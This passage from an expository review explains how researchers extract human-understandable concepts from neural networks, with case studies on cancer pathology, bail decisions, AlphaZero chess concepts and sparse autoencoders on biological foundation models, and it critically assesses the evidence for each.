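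The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed small clumps of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that no longer look much like normal tissue) next to fat. The researchers called it the tumour-adipose feature. When they ran the survival network on individual patches, this cluster had an average score of 2.76. The next highest cluster scored 0.97, and patches in which cancer had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a recognised danger sign, scored 1.03.

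The clusters came from the image-similarity network, so they do not show how the survival network represents tissue internally. The 200 clusters could also miss a pattern that affects the survival network but that the image-similarity network does not treat as a visual group. The tumour-adipose feature is a concept that people drew from the scores, much like the physical quantities in the aftershock study.

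### Whether people can recognise the feature

Two pathologists and three people without pathology training studied 50 examples of the feature. They then practised on 50 more patches, with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of which came from the cluster. The pathologists matched the cluster's labels on 87.0% and 90.5% of the new patches, and the others on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. All five co-authored the paper, so this test does not show how quickly an outsider would learn.

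The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the cluster. The figures imply that they differed on 13 patches and that both disagreed with the cluster on the same 16. If their disagreements with the cluster had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. The pathologists had evidently learned the same concept as each other, and it differed slightly from the one the cluster represented.

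The tumour-adipose feature is nearly crisp for single patches. Applying it to a whole patient is harder because a pathologist also has to decide how much of the tumour shows the feature. Wulczyn and colleagues say that doing this consistently would require scoring guidelines.

### How much of the prediction the feature carries

The percentage of a patient's patches in this cluster predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network. Its AUC was 0.661 in the first validation group and 0.682 in the second, which is about 81% and 98% of the network's advantage over guessing (0.5). For stage III patients in the second group, this percentage predicted survival better than the network did (0.682 compared with 0.655), though the uncertainty is large enough that the difference may be due to chance.

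These figures are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, which measure how much of the variation in the network's scores the clusters explain. The ten described clusters explain 57% to 61%, the other 190 add 16 to 19 percentage points, and 20% to 27% lies outside all the clusters. Much of the variation in the scores may have little to do with who survives. Most of the information useful for predicting deaths seems to be in the named feature or in things that accompany it.

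The feature still predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours of the same depth category, T3. They made this check because tumours that reach the fat around the bowel have usually penetrated its muscular wall, so the feature might have shown only depth, which doctors already use to judge a patient's outlook. They could not fully allow for differences in treatment, and they explored the clusters only after running the network on the validation patients, so the connection with survival needed confirmation from new patients.

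### Pathologists had noticed it too

Other researchers have since reported, in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), that pathologists can learn to score the feature and that their scores predict survival. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026) also reports that patients in whom the feature is widespread face a higher risk than those in whom it is confined to a small area. These results meet the requirement that people can check the concept without the network.

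Its novelty is less clear, because pathologists working without a network had described a very similar sign, SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue between them. The 2024 comparison of the two concepts treats them as independent discoveries that support each other. *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (2023) describes earlier work by Kather and colleagues, who sorted tissue into nine types and found that fat was one of five associated with poor survival. That result concerned fat in general, so the network's contribution was to point to tumour cells beside it.

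The human version is also more precisely defined. Observers using SARIFA decide, yes or no, whether tumour cells touch fat cells without tissue in between. A machine-made cluster has no such rule. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) found a related cluster, with inflammatory cells and fat but few tumour cells, that predicted spread to the lymph nodes. It cautions that such clusters may contain a variety of features, so that no precise definition fits every patch.

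More recent evidence supports the link between fat contact and survival. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups who already had risk scores from a deep-learning model. Direct contact between tumour and fat was more common among high-risk patients, as were poorly differentiated tumours and small clusters of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge. The studies in the 2026 SARIFA review all used existing records. None of this work shows that fat cells make the cancer more dangerous. Contact with fat could instead be a sign that a tumour spreads aggressively for other reasons.

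### What a judge's decision has to do with a face

Wulczyn and colleagues could ask pathologists to name a cluster because pathologists have a vocabulary for tissue. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted people with no special expertise to name patterns in images that differ in many ways at once. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, at which judges decide whether a defendant awaits trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence.

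Their data came from arrests between 2017 and 2020, with a mug shot of each defendant. After exclusions, 51,751 cases remained. They trained a network on the pixels to predict the judge's decision, keeping each person's arrests in the same part of the data. They left 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper, and the core findings were similar in those cases.

The network was a weak predictor in absolute terms, with an AUC of 0.625, while an image classifier that separates dogs from cats can reach about 0.99. But judges' decisions are hard to predict, and the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that Ludwig and Mullainathan could predict with all their data. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the highest and lowest quarters of the network's predictions, compared with 4.8 points between defendants arrested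 for violent and non-violent crimes.

### Morphing faces until people see the difference

Showing people photographs of real defendants with high and low predictions would not reveal which facial features affected the prediction. If faces varied in 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, two random faces would differ in about ten, and any of those could explain the difference in prediction. Averaging pixels doesn't help either, because a blend of two photographs does not look like a face.

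Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a network that generates realistic faces. They altered a face in the direction that most changed the predicted chance of detention, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. This produced pairs of artificial faces whose differences should mostly be relevant to the prediction.

They recruited people online to interpret the pairs rather than doing it themselves. They were concerned that researchers might project their own ideas onto the images, as people do with ink blots, and that nobody could then tell whether the network had contributed anything. Participants were paid for correctly guessing which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk. Their accuracy began slightly above 50% and rose to nearly 70% with feedback. The participants then described what they thought the difference was.

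Many participants gave the same answer, which the researchers summarised as "well-groomed". To check this name, they asked other people to rate real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. They then made new pairs of faces in which grooming stayed constant. Participants consistently described one face as wider, rounder or puffier, and the researchers called this feature "heavy-faced".

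This procedure tests a name as part of the search for it. If participants had succeeded at the guessing task by using a detail they could not describe, their descriptions would have led the second group to rate the wrong thing, and those ratings would probably not have matched the predictions.

### How much the two features explain

Ludwig and Mullainathan collected data on characteristics that earlier research had shown can influence reactions to a face: age, gender, race and skin colour, and ratings of how dominant, trustworthy, attractive and competent each person looked. Together these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding them to a model of the judges' decisions barely reduced the network's predictive power, and adding people's guesses about whom the judge would detain also made little difference.

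The two new features account for a far larger share of the predictions than race, skin colour and the other known variables, except gender. But grooming alone explains only a fraction of what the network learned, which Ludwig and Mullainathan take as a sign that many other features remain to be found.

Well-groomed defendants and heavy-faced defendants were both less likely to be detained. The gap in detention rates between the top and bottom quarters was 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heavy-facedness, roughly a quarter and a third of the 20.4-point gap for the network's full prediction. The two features overlap with each other and with known features, so these fractions can't be added together, but they suggest that the two features together leave much of the network's predictive power unexplained.

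The features also seem to have been new to specialists. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not already know of them.

### Confounding

A correlation between grooming and release does not show that judges respond to grooming. Someone who looks dishevelled in a mug shot may have been ill, homeless or intoxicated when arrested, and the judge may have learned this from the police report or statements in court, which were not available to the network. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the features do not appear to be stand-ins for substance abuse, mental health or socioeconomic status, but they acknowledge that their study can't establish a cause.

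They also ran an experiment in which ordinary participants acted as judges. Each saw a criminal record and a mug shot that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to detain the less well-groomed and the less heavy-faced versions. Since the alterations were random, the appearance of the face must have affected their decisions. No one has yet tested whether it also affects real judges, who have experience and hear more evidence.

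Another possibility is that some faces indicate a higher risk of reoffending, and that judges use this information correctly. Ludwig and Mullainathan examined this possibility and tentatively concluded that the face's influence mostly reflects mistakes by judges. They point out that their procedure does not depend on this conclusion, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses for others to test.

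### Objections to using faces

Any study that links faces to criminal justice is likely to be compared to phrenology, the discredited practice of inferring character from the shape of the head. Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that their network predicts what judges do, not what defendants are like. The distinction is sound, but a reader could easily miss it, because "heavy-faced defendants are more likely to go free" sounds like a statement about the defendants.

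The images came from a public website, but publishing them could reinforce stereotypes about race and crime. The people in them had been arrested, not necessarily convicted, and about 69% were Black. The published paper therefore shows only artificial faces of white men, but the participants who rated and named features saw images representative of all the county's defendants.

The term "well-groomed" also has a weakness, because people may judge tidiness by standards that vary with race or class, for instance in how they view different hairstyles. Statistical controls for race remove average differences between groups, but not differences in what the raters count as tidy. Other raters might therefore judge the same faces differently, which makes this concept less precisely defined than a DNA motif or a spacing of 10.5 bases.

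Ludwig and Mullainathan identify a broader limit, which is that their procedure depends on people to name the patterns. It can show that a familiar quality matters where nobody suspected it, but it cannot produce an entirely new concept, as gravity and probability once were, because participants can describe only differences they already have words for.

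## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's hidden activations for directions that might represent unfamiliar ideas. They collected positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four of the world's best players to study. Unlike Ludwig and Mullainathan, they tried to teach the network's concepts without putting them into words.

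AlphaZero suits this test because it plays far better than any person and learned only from its own games, so it cannot have copied its concepts from people. Schut and colleagues give three possible reasons for its strength: raw computing power, new ways of using familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. People cannot copy the computing power, so the researchers look for the other two.

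Scoring AlphaZero's inputs by importance would not help players much. The inputs encode the board and its recent history, and a high score for a bishop on a certain square would not show a player the plan behind its placement.

### Human concepts that AlphaZero learned on its own

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search repeatedly uses the network to explore what might follow each move.

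*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* examined only the network. The researchers wrote 116 chess concepts as exact functions of the position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the network's activations for up to 100,000 positions from a large game archive and tested them on 30,000 more.

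Many probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, but improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's layers. The researchers concluded that the later layers either choose moves or compute something that the probes didn't test for.

Some human concepts matched AlphaZero's activations less well as it grew stronger. For example, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from the activations and then harder. The researchers also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The activations apparently reflected the capture before it happened.

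A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. To look for unfamiliar ones, Schut and colleagues needed a method that did not start from a human label.

### A vector from two lines of play

A vector v represents a concept and has one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

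The search supplies the data. From a given position, it produces a preferred line of play, and also many lines that it rated lower or explored less. Let z_t⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The method then solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t up to T

where d is the number of activations and T is the length of the line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of v to zero, in keeping with the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a computer could get stuck.

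Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the two lines gave these values:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| After move 2 | (6, 2, 4) | (4, 3, 3) | (2, −1, 1) |

If the preferred line must score at least 1 point higher under v each time, both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2) work. The absolute values of their entries add up to 0.5 and 3, respectively, so the method selects (0.5, 0, 0), which uses a single activation.

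The printed formula does not include the requirement of at least 1 point. Its constraints allow v to be zero everywhere, which gives the smallest possible sum, so the actual computation must have used some further condition, such as a minimum gap, to rule this out.

AlphaZero may also choose a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For these cases, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines with similar search ratings, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off after the first or second move, to narrow the possible vectors and reduce the chance that one vector mixes several concepts.

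Finding such a vector proves little by itself. The layers Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 activations, and a single line of play supplies only a few inequalities, so some vector will nearly always fit, even if the position has nothing in common with any other. They expected many of their vectors to represent familiar concepts or to apply to only one position, so most of the work was filtering them.

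### Where to look

The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it should score about 61% against the other. A difference between their moves probably involves something that AlphaZero learned late in training.

To choose the layers, they fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmaster games, and calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

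| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The rank was higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, by about 5% at layer 19 and 3% at layer 23, so Schut and colleagues concentrated their search for concepts on those layers. They treat the rank as a rough measure of the number of concepts and take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack.

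That reading is generous, because AlphaZero's games are longer and may contain more varied positions. The researchers reply that the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero, but this rules out only the simplest kind of extra variety. Unusual combinations of ordinary features could still raise the rank deeper in the network without forming an idea that anyone could learn.

### Teaching a weaker network first

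The first filter tests whether the concept can help another player. Schut and colleagues collected prototypes for each vector, which are example positions where the preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. They then used an earlier version of AlphaZero, from partway through training, as the student. It was the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

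The researchers trained the student on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished program's, then counted how often the two agreed on prototypes the student had not seen. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations by self-play.

Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so as a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the control students did. Prototypes therefore seem to be good lessons in general, so only part of the improvement can be due to the particular concept.

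This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### Comparing the concepts with human games

The second filter measures novelty. For each layer, the researchers found the main directions of variation in the activations from human games, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and the corresponding directions from AlphaZero's games, u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They then checked how closely the first k directions of each kind could reproduce the concept vector:

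novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The coefficients β and γ give the best fit in each case. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions leave a smaller error than the human ones. For example, with k = 1, if v is (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), then the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, and the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept only vectors with a positive score for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1% of the vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates after both filters.

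The test somewhat favours AlphaZero, because the vectors came from positions in its own games and would tend to match directions from those games. A low score for human games also doesn't show that strong players are unaware of an idea. They may know it but rarely have a chance to use it, or they may avoid it because it is too hard to carry out under time pressure. Expert players' reactions are therefore a useful second check on novelty.

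### The study with four grandmasters

The four participants rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all hold or have held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

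Players had up to two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third, according to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues. A player with 12 puzzles therefore had about ten minutes to solve each one and five to study each answer.

| Grandmaster | Concepts | Correct before | Correct after | Reported change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
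| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

"Correct" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move. The last result should probably be 7 of 16, since that matches the reported gain of 6 percentage points, while 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9. On that assumption, the players together improved from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 52 (46%).

### What the puzzles were like

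In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading 9 points for 6 on the usual scale of piece values. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise leave White in a lost position.

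A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares White to offer the pawn in front of its king. White offers the pawn to gain space and open the position at an awkward time for Black. Players normally avoid such pawn offers because they lose material and weaken the king.

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One said the positions were very complicated and it wasn't easy to understand what to do. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

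Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. To learn more, they graphed how the new vectors relate to vectors for familiar concepts, and found that this concept's vector was linked to those for controlling space and recapturing pieces. Many chess plans involve both, so a player learns little from the links.

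### How strong the evidence is

The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and describe this as statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. The score for a concept can change only by a whole number, and the players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With those results and an average gain of 0.85, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32.

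With the larger figure, the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This would still be fair evidence of improvement if the results for the 13 concepts were independent, but they came from only four people. A simpler test compares the eight rises with the two falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers.

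Results for single concepts are even weaker evidence of learning. A player whose chance of solving each puzzle stayed at one in four would go from solving none of four to solving at least two of four about 8% of the time. One such jump among 13 concepts would be unsurprising even if nobody had learned anything.

The larger problem is that the study had no human control group. Schut and colleagues compared student networks trained on prototypes with others trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for people. The players had spent two hours on similar puzzles before the final test, so practice alone may have helped them. They may also have learned a general lesson from the answers, to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet one.

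On this second possibility, the researchers argue that top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas and are harder to prime than weaker players. That may be true, but the same players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase, so they could easily have learned from a dozen solutions what kind of answer to expect.

A better design would teach each player some of the concepts and test the player on all of them. If scores rose only for the concepts a player was taught, general practice could not explain the gain. Another group could study ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games for the same length of time. This comparison matters because players have been learning from AlphaZero's published games for years. One of the four participants was the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, according to the acknowledgements in Schut and colleagues' preprint. He had already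 analysed AlphaZero's opening play as a co-author of the probing study.

### A concept or a set of examples

The final puzzles were new, so the players cannot have memorised their answers. They either learned something that applied to other positions or got better with practice. Nobody tested whether what they learned corresponds to the vector.

Wulczyn and colleagues made that kind of check when they compared pathologists' labels for the tumour-adipose feature with the cluster's. A chess version would mix examples of several concepts and ask players to sort them. The players would also need to study the same concepts. In this experiment each player had a different set, so it can't show whether two people who see the same examples learn the same idea.

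If the gain is real, the study passed on a skill by example, much as chess coaches do when they give a student a series of puzzles on one theme. The natural slope is a different kind of success, because anyone can calculate it from its definition. Telling whether a new chess position is an example of the concept requires AlphaZero's activations, so the concept is not crisp. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, and their method does not produce a written description.

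The study does well on one of the three tests for an extracted concept, since the ideas clearly came from analysing the model. The evidence for novelty is reasonable but incomplete. The independent check is the weakest part because, although the players found the moves without AlphaZero's help, AlphaZero's own choices were the standard for which moves were right. Another strong engine could confirm that the moves are good, but not that they are examples of a single idea.

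### Learning from Go programs, and strategies in explicit form

Go players have learned from programs without anyone extracting vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, on a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved since superhuman programs appeared. It attributes the improvement to players breaking away from traditional strategies. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites several other studies of how professionals' decisions and results changed. This research covers far more players than the grandmaster study and concerns real games, but it doesn't identify separate concepts. It also makes the missing comparison more important. If players improve just by studying a strong program's moves, a concept vector is worth extracting only if it teaches them faster or teaches something they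 would otherwise miss.

Some researchers start with strategies that people can read. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) builds a model of chess strategy from ideas in chess literature and has a program learn strategies in that form. The learned strategies approximate a human beginner better than a random baseline does. A player could use such a strategy without consulting a network, but it is far too basic to surprise a grandmaster.

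Other groups can only partly repeat the AlphaZero study. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are private. Lc0, an open-source version of AlphaZero that still competes at the highest level of computer chess, would be a natural substitute. But its activations would give different vectors, so a new team would have to repeat the search and both filters before teaching any players.

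## Reading features out of large biological models

BPNet predicted where proteins bind, the survival model predicted deaths, and AlphaZero played one game. Many newer models in biology are instead foundation models, large networks that researchers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. ESM-2, for example, is a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. A network that does this well may have learned a good deal about how proteins fold and what they do, but it has no single output that a researcher could trace back to a few inputs.

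Researchers therefore try to catalogue what the activations represent, then look for entries that biologists don't recognise. Reading neurons one at a time often fails because a single neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think there is ample evidence for this. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once. Researchers usually look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder.

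### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It has many features available for the job, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths f:

f = max(0, W·x + c)

Here W is a matrix of weights, c is a list of constants, and the maximum replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

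x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m·d_m

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant starting point. The directions together form the dictionary, which usually has several times more entries than there are activations. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and reducing the strengths.

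Suppose a layer has only two activations, and three kinds of protein produce the values (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can represent each kind with one feature, if the encoder is

- f₁ = max(0, x₁ − ¾x₂)
- f₂ = max(0, x₂ − 4⁄3·x₁)
- f₃ = max(0, 5⁄3·x₁ + 5⁄4·x₂ − 5)

| Activations | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Reconstruction | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
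| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | 0.3 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0.5 |

The decoder could also build (3, 4) from three units of the first direction and four of the second, but the penalty would then be 0.7. Using a separate feature for the third kind of protein gives a smaller penalty, so training produces three features for two activations.

The penalty also distorts the strengths slightly. For the third protein, the loss is (5 − f₃)² + 0.1f₃, which is lowest at f₃ = 4.95 rather than 5. Some designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

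Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations in one layer of a language model with the best available reconstruction usually reduced the model's predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Autoencoders have changed since then, and the estimate was for language models. But a dictionary that leaves out part of the activations may leave out the concepts that nobody has thought of.

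### How features get their names

After training, a feature is a numbered direction with no name. To learn what it represents, researchers run many sequences through the model and collect the places where the feature is strongest. They can then compare those places with a database such as Swiss-Prot, where curators have marked binding sites, structural elements and other known parts of proteins.

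Suppose a feature is active at 100 positions, and the database marks 60 of them as binding zinc. The feature scores 60% whether the other 40 are false positives or real zinc-binding sites that the curators missed. A feature that finds real sites missing from the database will therefore score lower than one that finds only the listed sites.

If a concept is missing from the database, even a feature that represents it cleanly will be left unexplained, along with the noise. Matching also overstates how many features represent familiar concepts. With 10,000 features and 100 annotations there are a million possible pairs, so some will match by luck. Researchers can catch these false matches by checking them on proteins that they did not use to find them.

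A biologist or a language model can instead write a description of the strongest examples. A good test of the description is to use it alone to predict where the feature will be active in new sequences. This method doesn't rely on the database, but it is still limited to existing vocabulary, since the language model learned its biology from published papers. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran into the same limit when they asked people to describe faces.

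The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also make it look neater than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a language-model feature that seemed to mean "God". Such a feature might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

One useful control is a network with random weights. It has learned no biology, but it preserves some of the structure in its input, so a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations can produce features that look meaningful. Average interpretability scores often don't distinguish these features from those of a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of control to test attribution methods. The PatternMiner study found that random combinations of activations did as well as its best sparse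 feature.

### Proteins: known concepts and missing labels

According to Posner and colleagues, the work on ESM-2 has recovered well-established concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Much of this work comes from three projects, which differ in how far they went beyond known concepts.

InterPLM, a 2024 project by Elana Simon and James Zou, compared features with Swiss-Prot annotations. It found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons matched known concepts, covering 15. If the 2,548 features and 143 concepts come from the same layer, that layer had about 18 features per concept. Some concepts therefore match several features, and the dictionary may divide some of them much more finely than biologists do.

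Simon and Zou also used the features to look for missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marked the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also active on a protein that had no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, listed the pattern there, which confirmed independently of the model that the label was missing. The feature did not reveal a new concept, because biologists had defined the Nudix box long before.

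In a 2025 PNAS paper, Onkar Gujral and colleagues linked features to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, and had the language model Claude describe features automatically. Many features corresponded to particular protein families or functions. As in the InterPLM work, they found sparse features easier to interpret than single neurons, but the names given to the features again came from existing biology.

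Etowah Adams and colleagues (2025) came closest to looking for new mechanisms. They found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both general features and features specific to one protein family. They trained linear models on the features to predict properties such as a protein's heat resistance and its location in the cell. Some of the most predictive features matched sequence patterns that biologists already knew to affect these properties. Others had no known role, and the researchers hypothesized that these might reflect unknown mechanisms.

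A hypothesis of this kind needs a laboratory test, such as changing the amino acids where the feature is active and measuring whether the protein becomes less stable. Prediction alone is weak evidence, because members of a protein family share an ancestor and therefore many traits. A feature that is active across a protein family will predict all of those traits, including those unrelated to the part of the sequence it responds to. Avsec and colleagues had a similar problem with the long matching copies of retrotransposons.

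### Evo 2 and the genome

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, learned to predict the next base in genomes from across the tree of life. They worked with Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, to train a sparse autoencoder on the model. Its features included ones for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, motifs where proteins bind, and helices in the proteins that the DNA encodes. Biologists already knew about all of these, but Evo 2 learned them from the sequences without labels for them.

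One feature was active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, and was first matched to that database label. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep from earlier infections, so "viral origin" seems to be a better name than the narrower "prophage". This corrects the description of the feature, but biologists already knew that spacers come from viruses.

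The team also applied features for coding regions to the woolly mammoth genome, which has few annotations. This is a practical use of a known concept, so the concept fails the novelty test, even if some of the genes it marks turn out to be new.

Some patterns in a model's activations are curves or surfaces rather than single directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples. In language models, the days of the week and the months of the year form loops, and in a genomic model, the tree of life lies on a complicated curved surface. A sparse autoencoder would tend to cut such a curve into separate features, each active along one stretch, and someone looking at the list of features might not notice that they belong together. The tree-of-life surface recovers known biology, and its evolutionary relationships can be checked against trees that biologists built by other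 means.

### A claimed signal of Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds biological models, announced a new kind of biomarker for Alzheimer's disease. They had analysed a model of cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire says a "previously-unknown class" of biomarkers appeared as a clean curve in an epigenomic model, one that also takes in chemical marks on the DNA. It makes this claim in a single clause, citing a 2026 report by Wang and colleagues.

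The signal the companies announced was fragment length. This would be a crisp concept. Any laboratory that sequences DNA from blood can measure the lengths, summarise them in a few numbers and fit a simple classifier, all without the original model. Fragment length would also explain the curve, because it is a single continuous quantity.

Enzymes tend to cut DNA between the nucleosomes it is wound around, so fragment lengths carry information about which cells died and how. Cancer researchers had already used these lengths to detect tumours from blood samples, but the link to Alzheimer's disease could be new.

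That link needs a demanding test, because fragment lengths also depend on how long blood stands before processing and on the laboratory's methods. If the patients' samples came from one clinic and the healthy volunteers' from another, a classifier could succeed by distinguishing the clinics, and held-out accuracy on the same collection of samples would not reveal this. A convincing test would apply a classifier based only on fragment length to patients and volunteers recruited elsewhere, matched for age and with their blood handled identically. It would also compare the classifier with existing blood tests for the disease.

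Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because its business is interpreting networks and a medical discovery is excellent advertising. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, a month after the announcement. The claim may still be true, but the company's own description of it is not independent confirmation. The finding is best treated as a promising lead whose value depends on tests in other groups of patients.

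### Cell models that learned which genes go together

The results for single-cell models are more discouraging. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Biologists hoped these models would learn gene regulation, meaning which genes switch others on and off.

Suppose gene R switches on both A and B. Across thousands of cells, A and B rise and fall together, which biologists call co-expression, so a model trained to fill in hidden values can predict B very well from A. But disabling A leaves B unchanged, and only disabling R lowers it. Because the training task rewards accurate predictions from any source, a strong connection from A to B inside the model may look like regulation when there is none.

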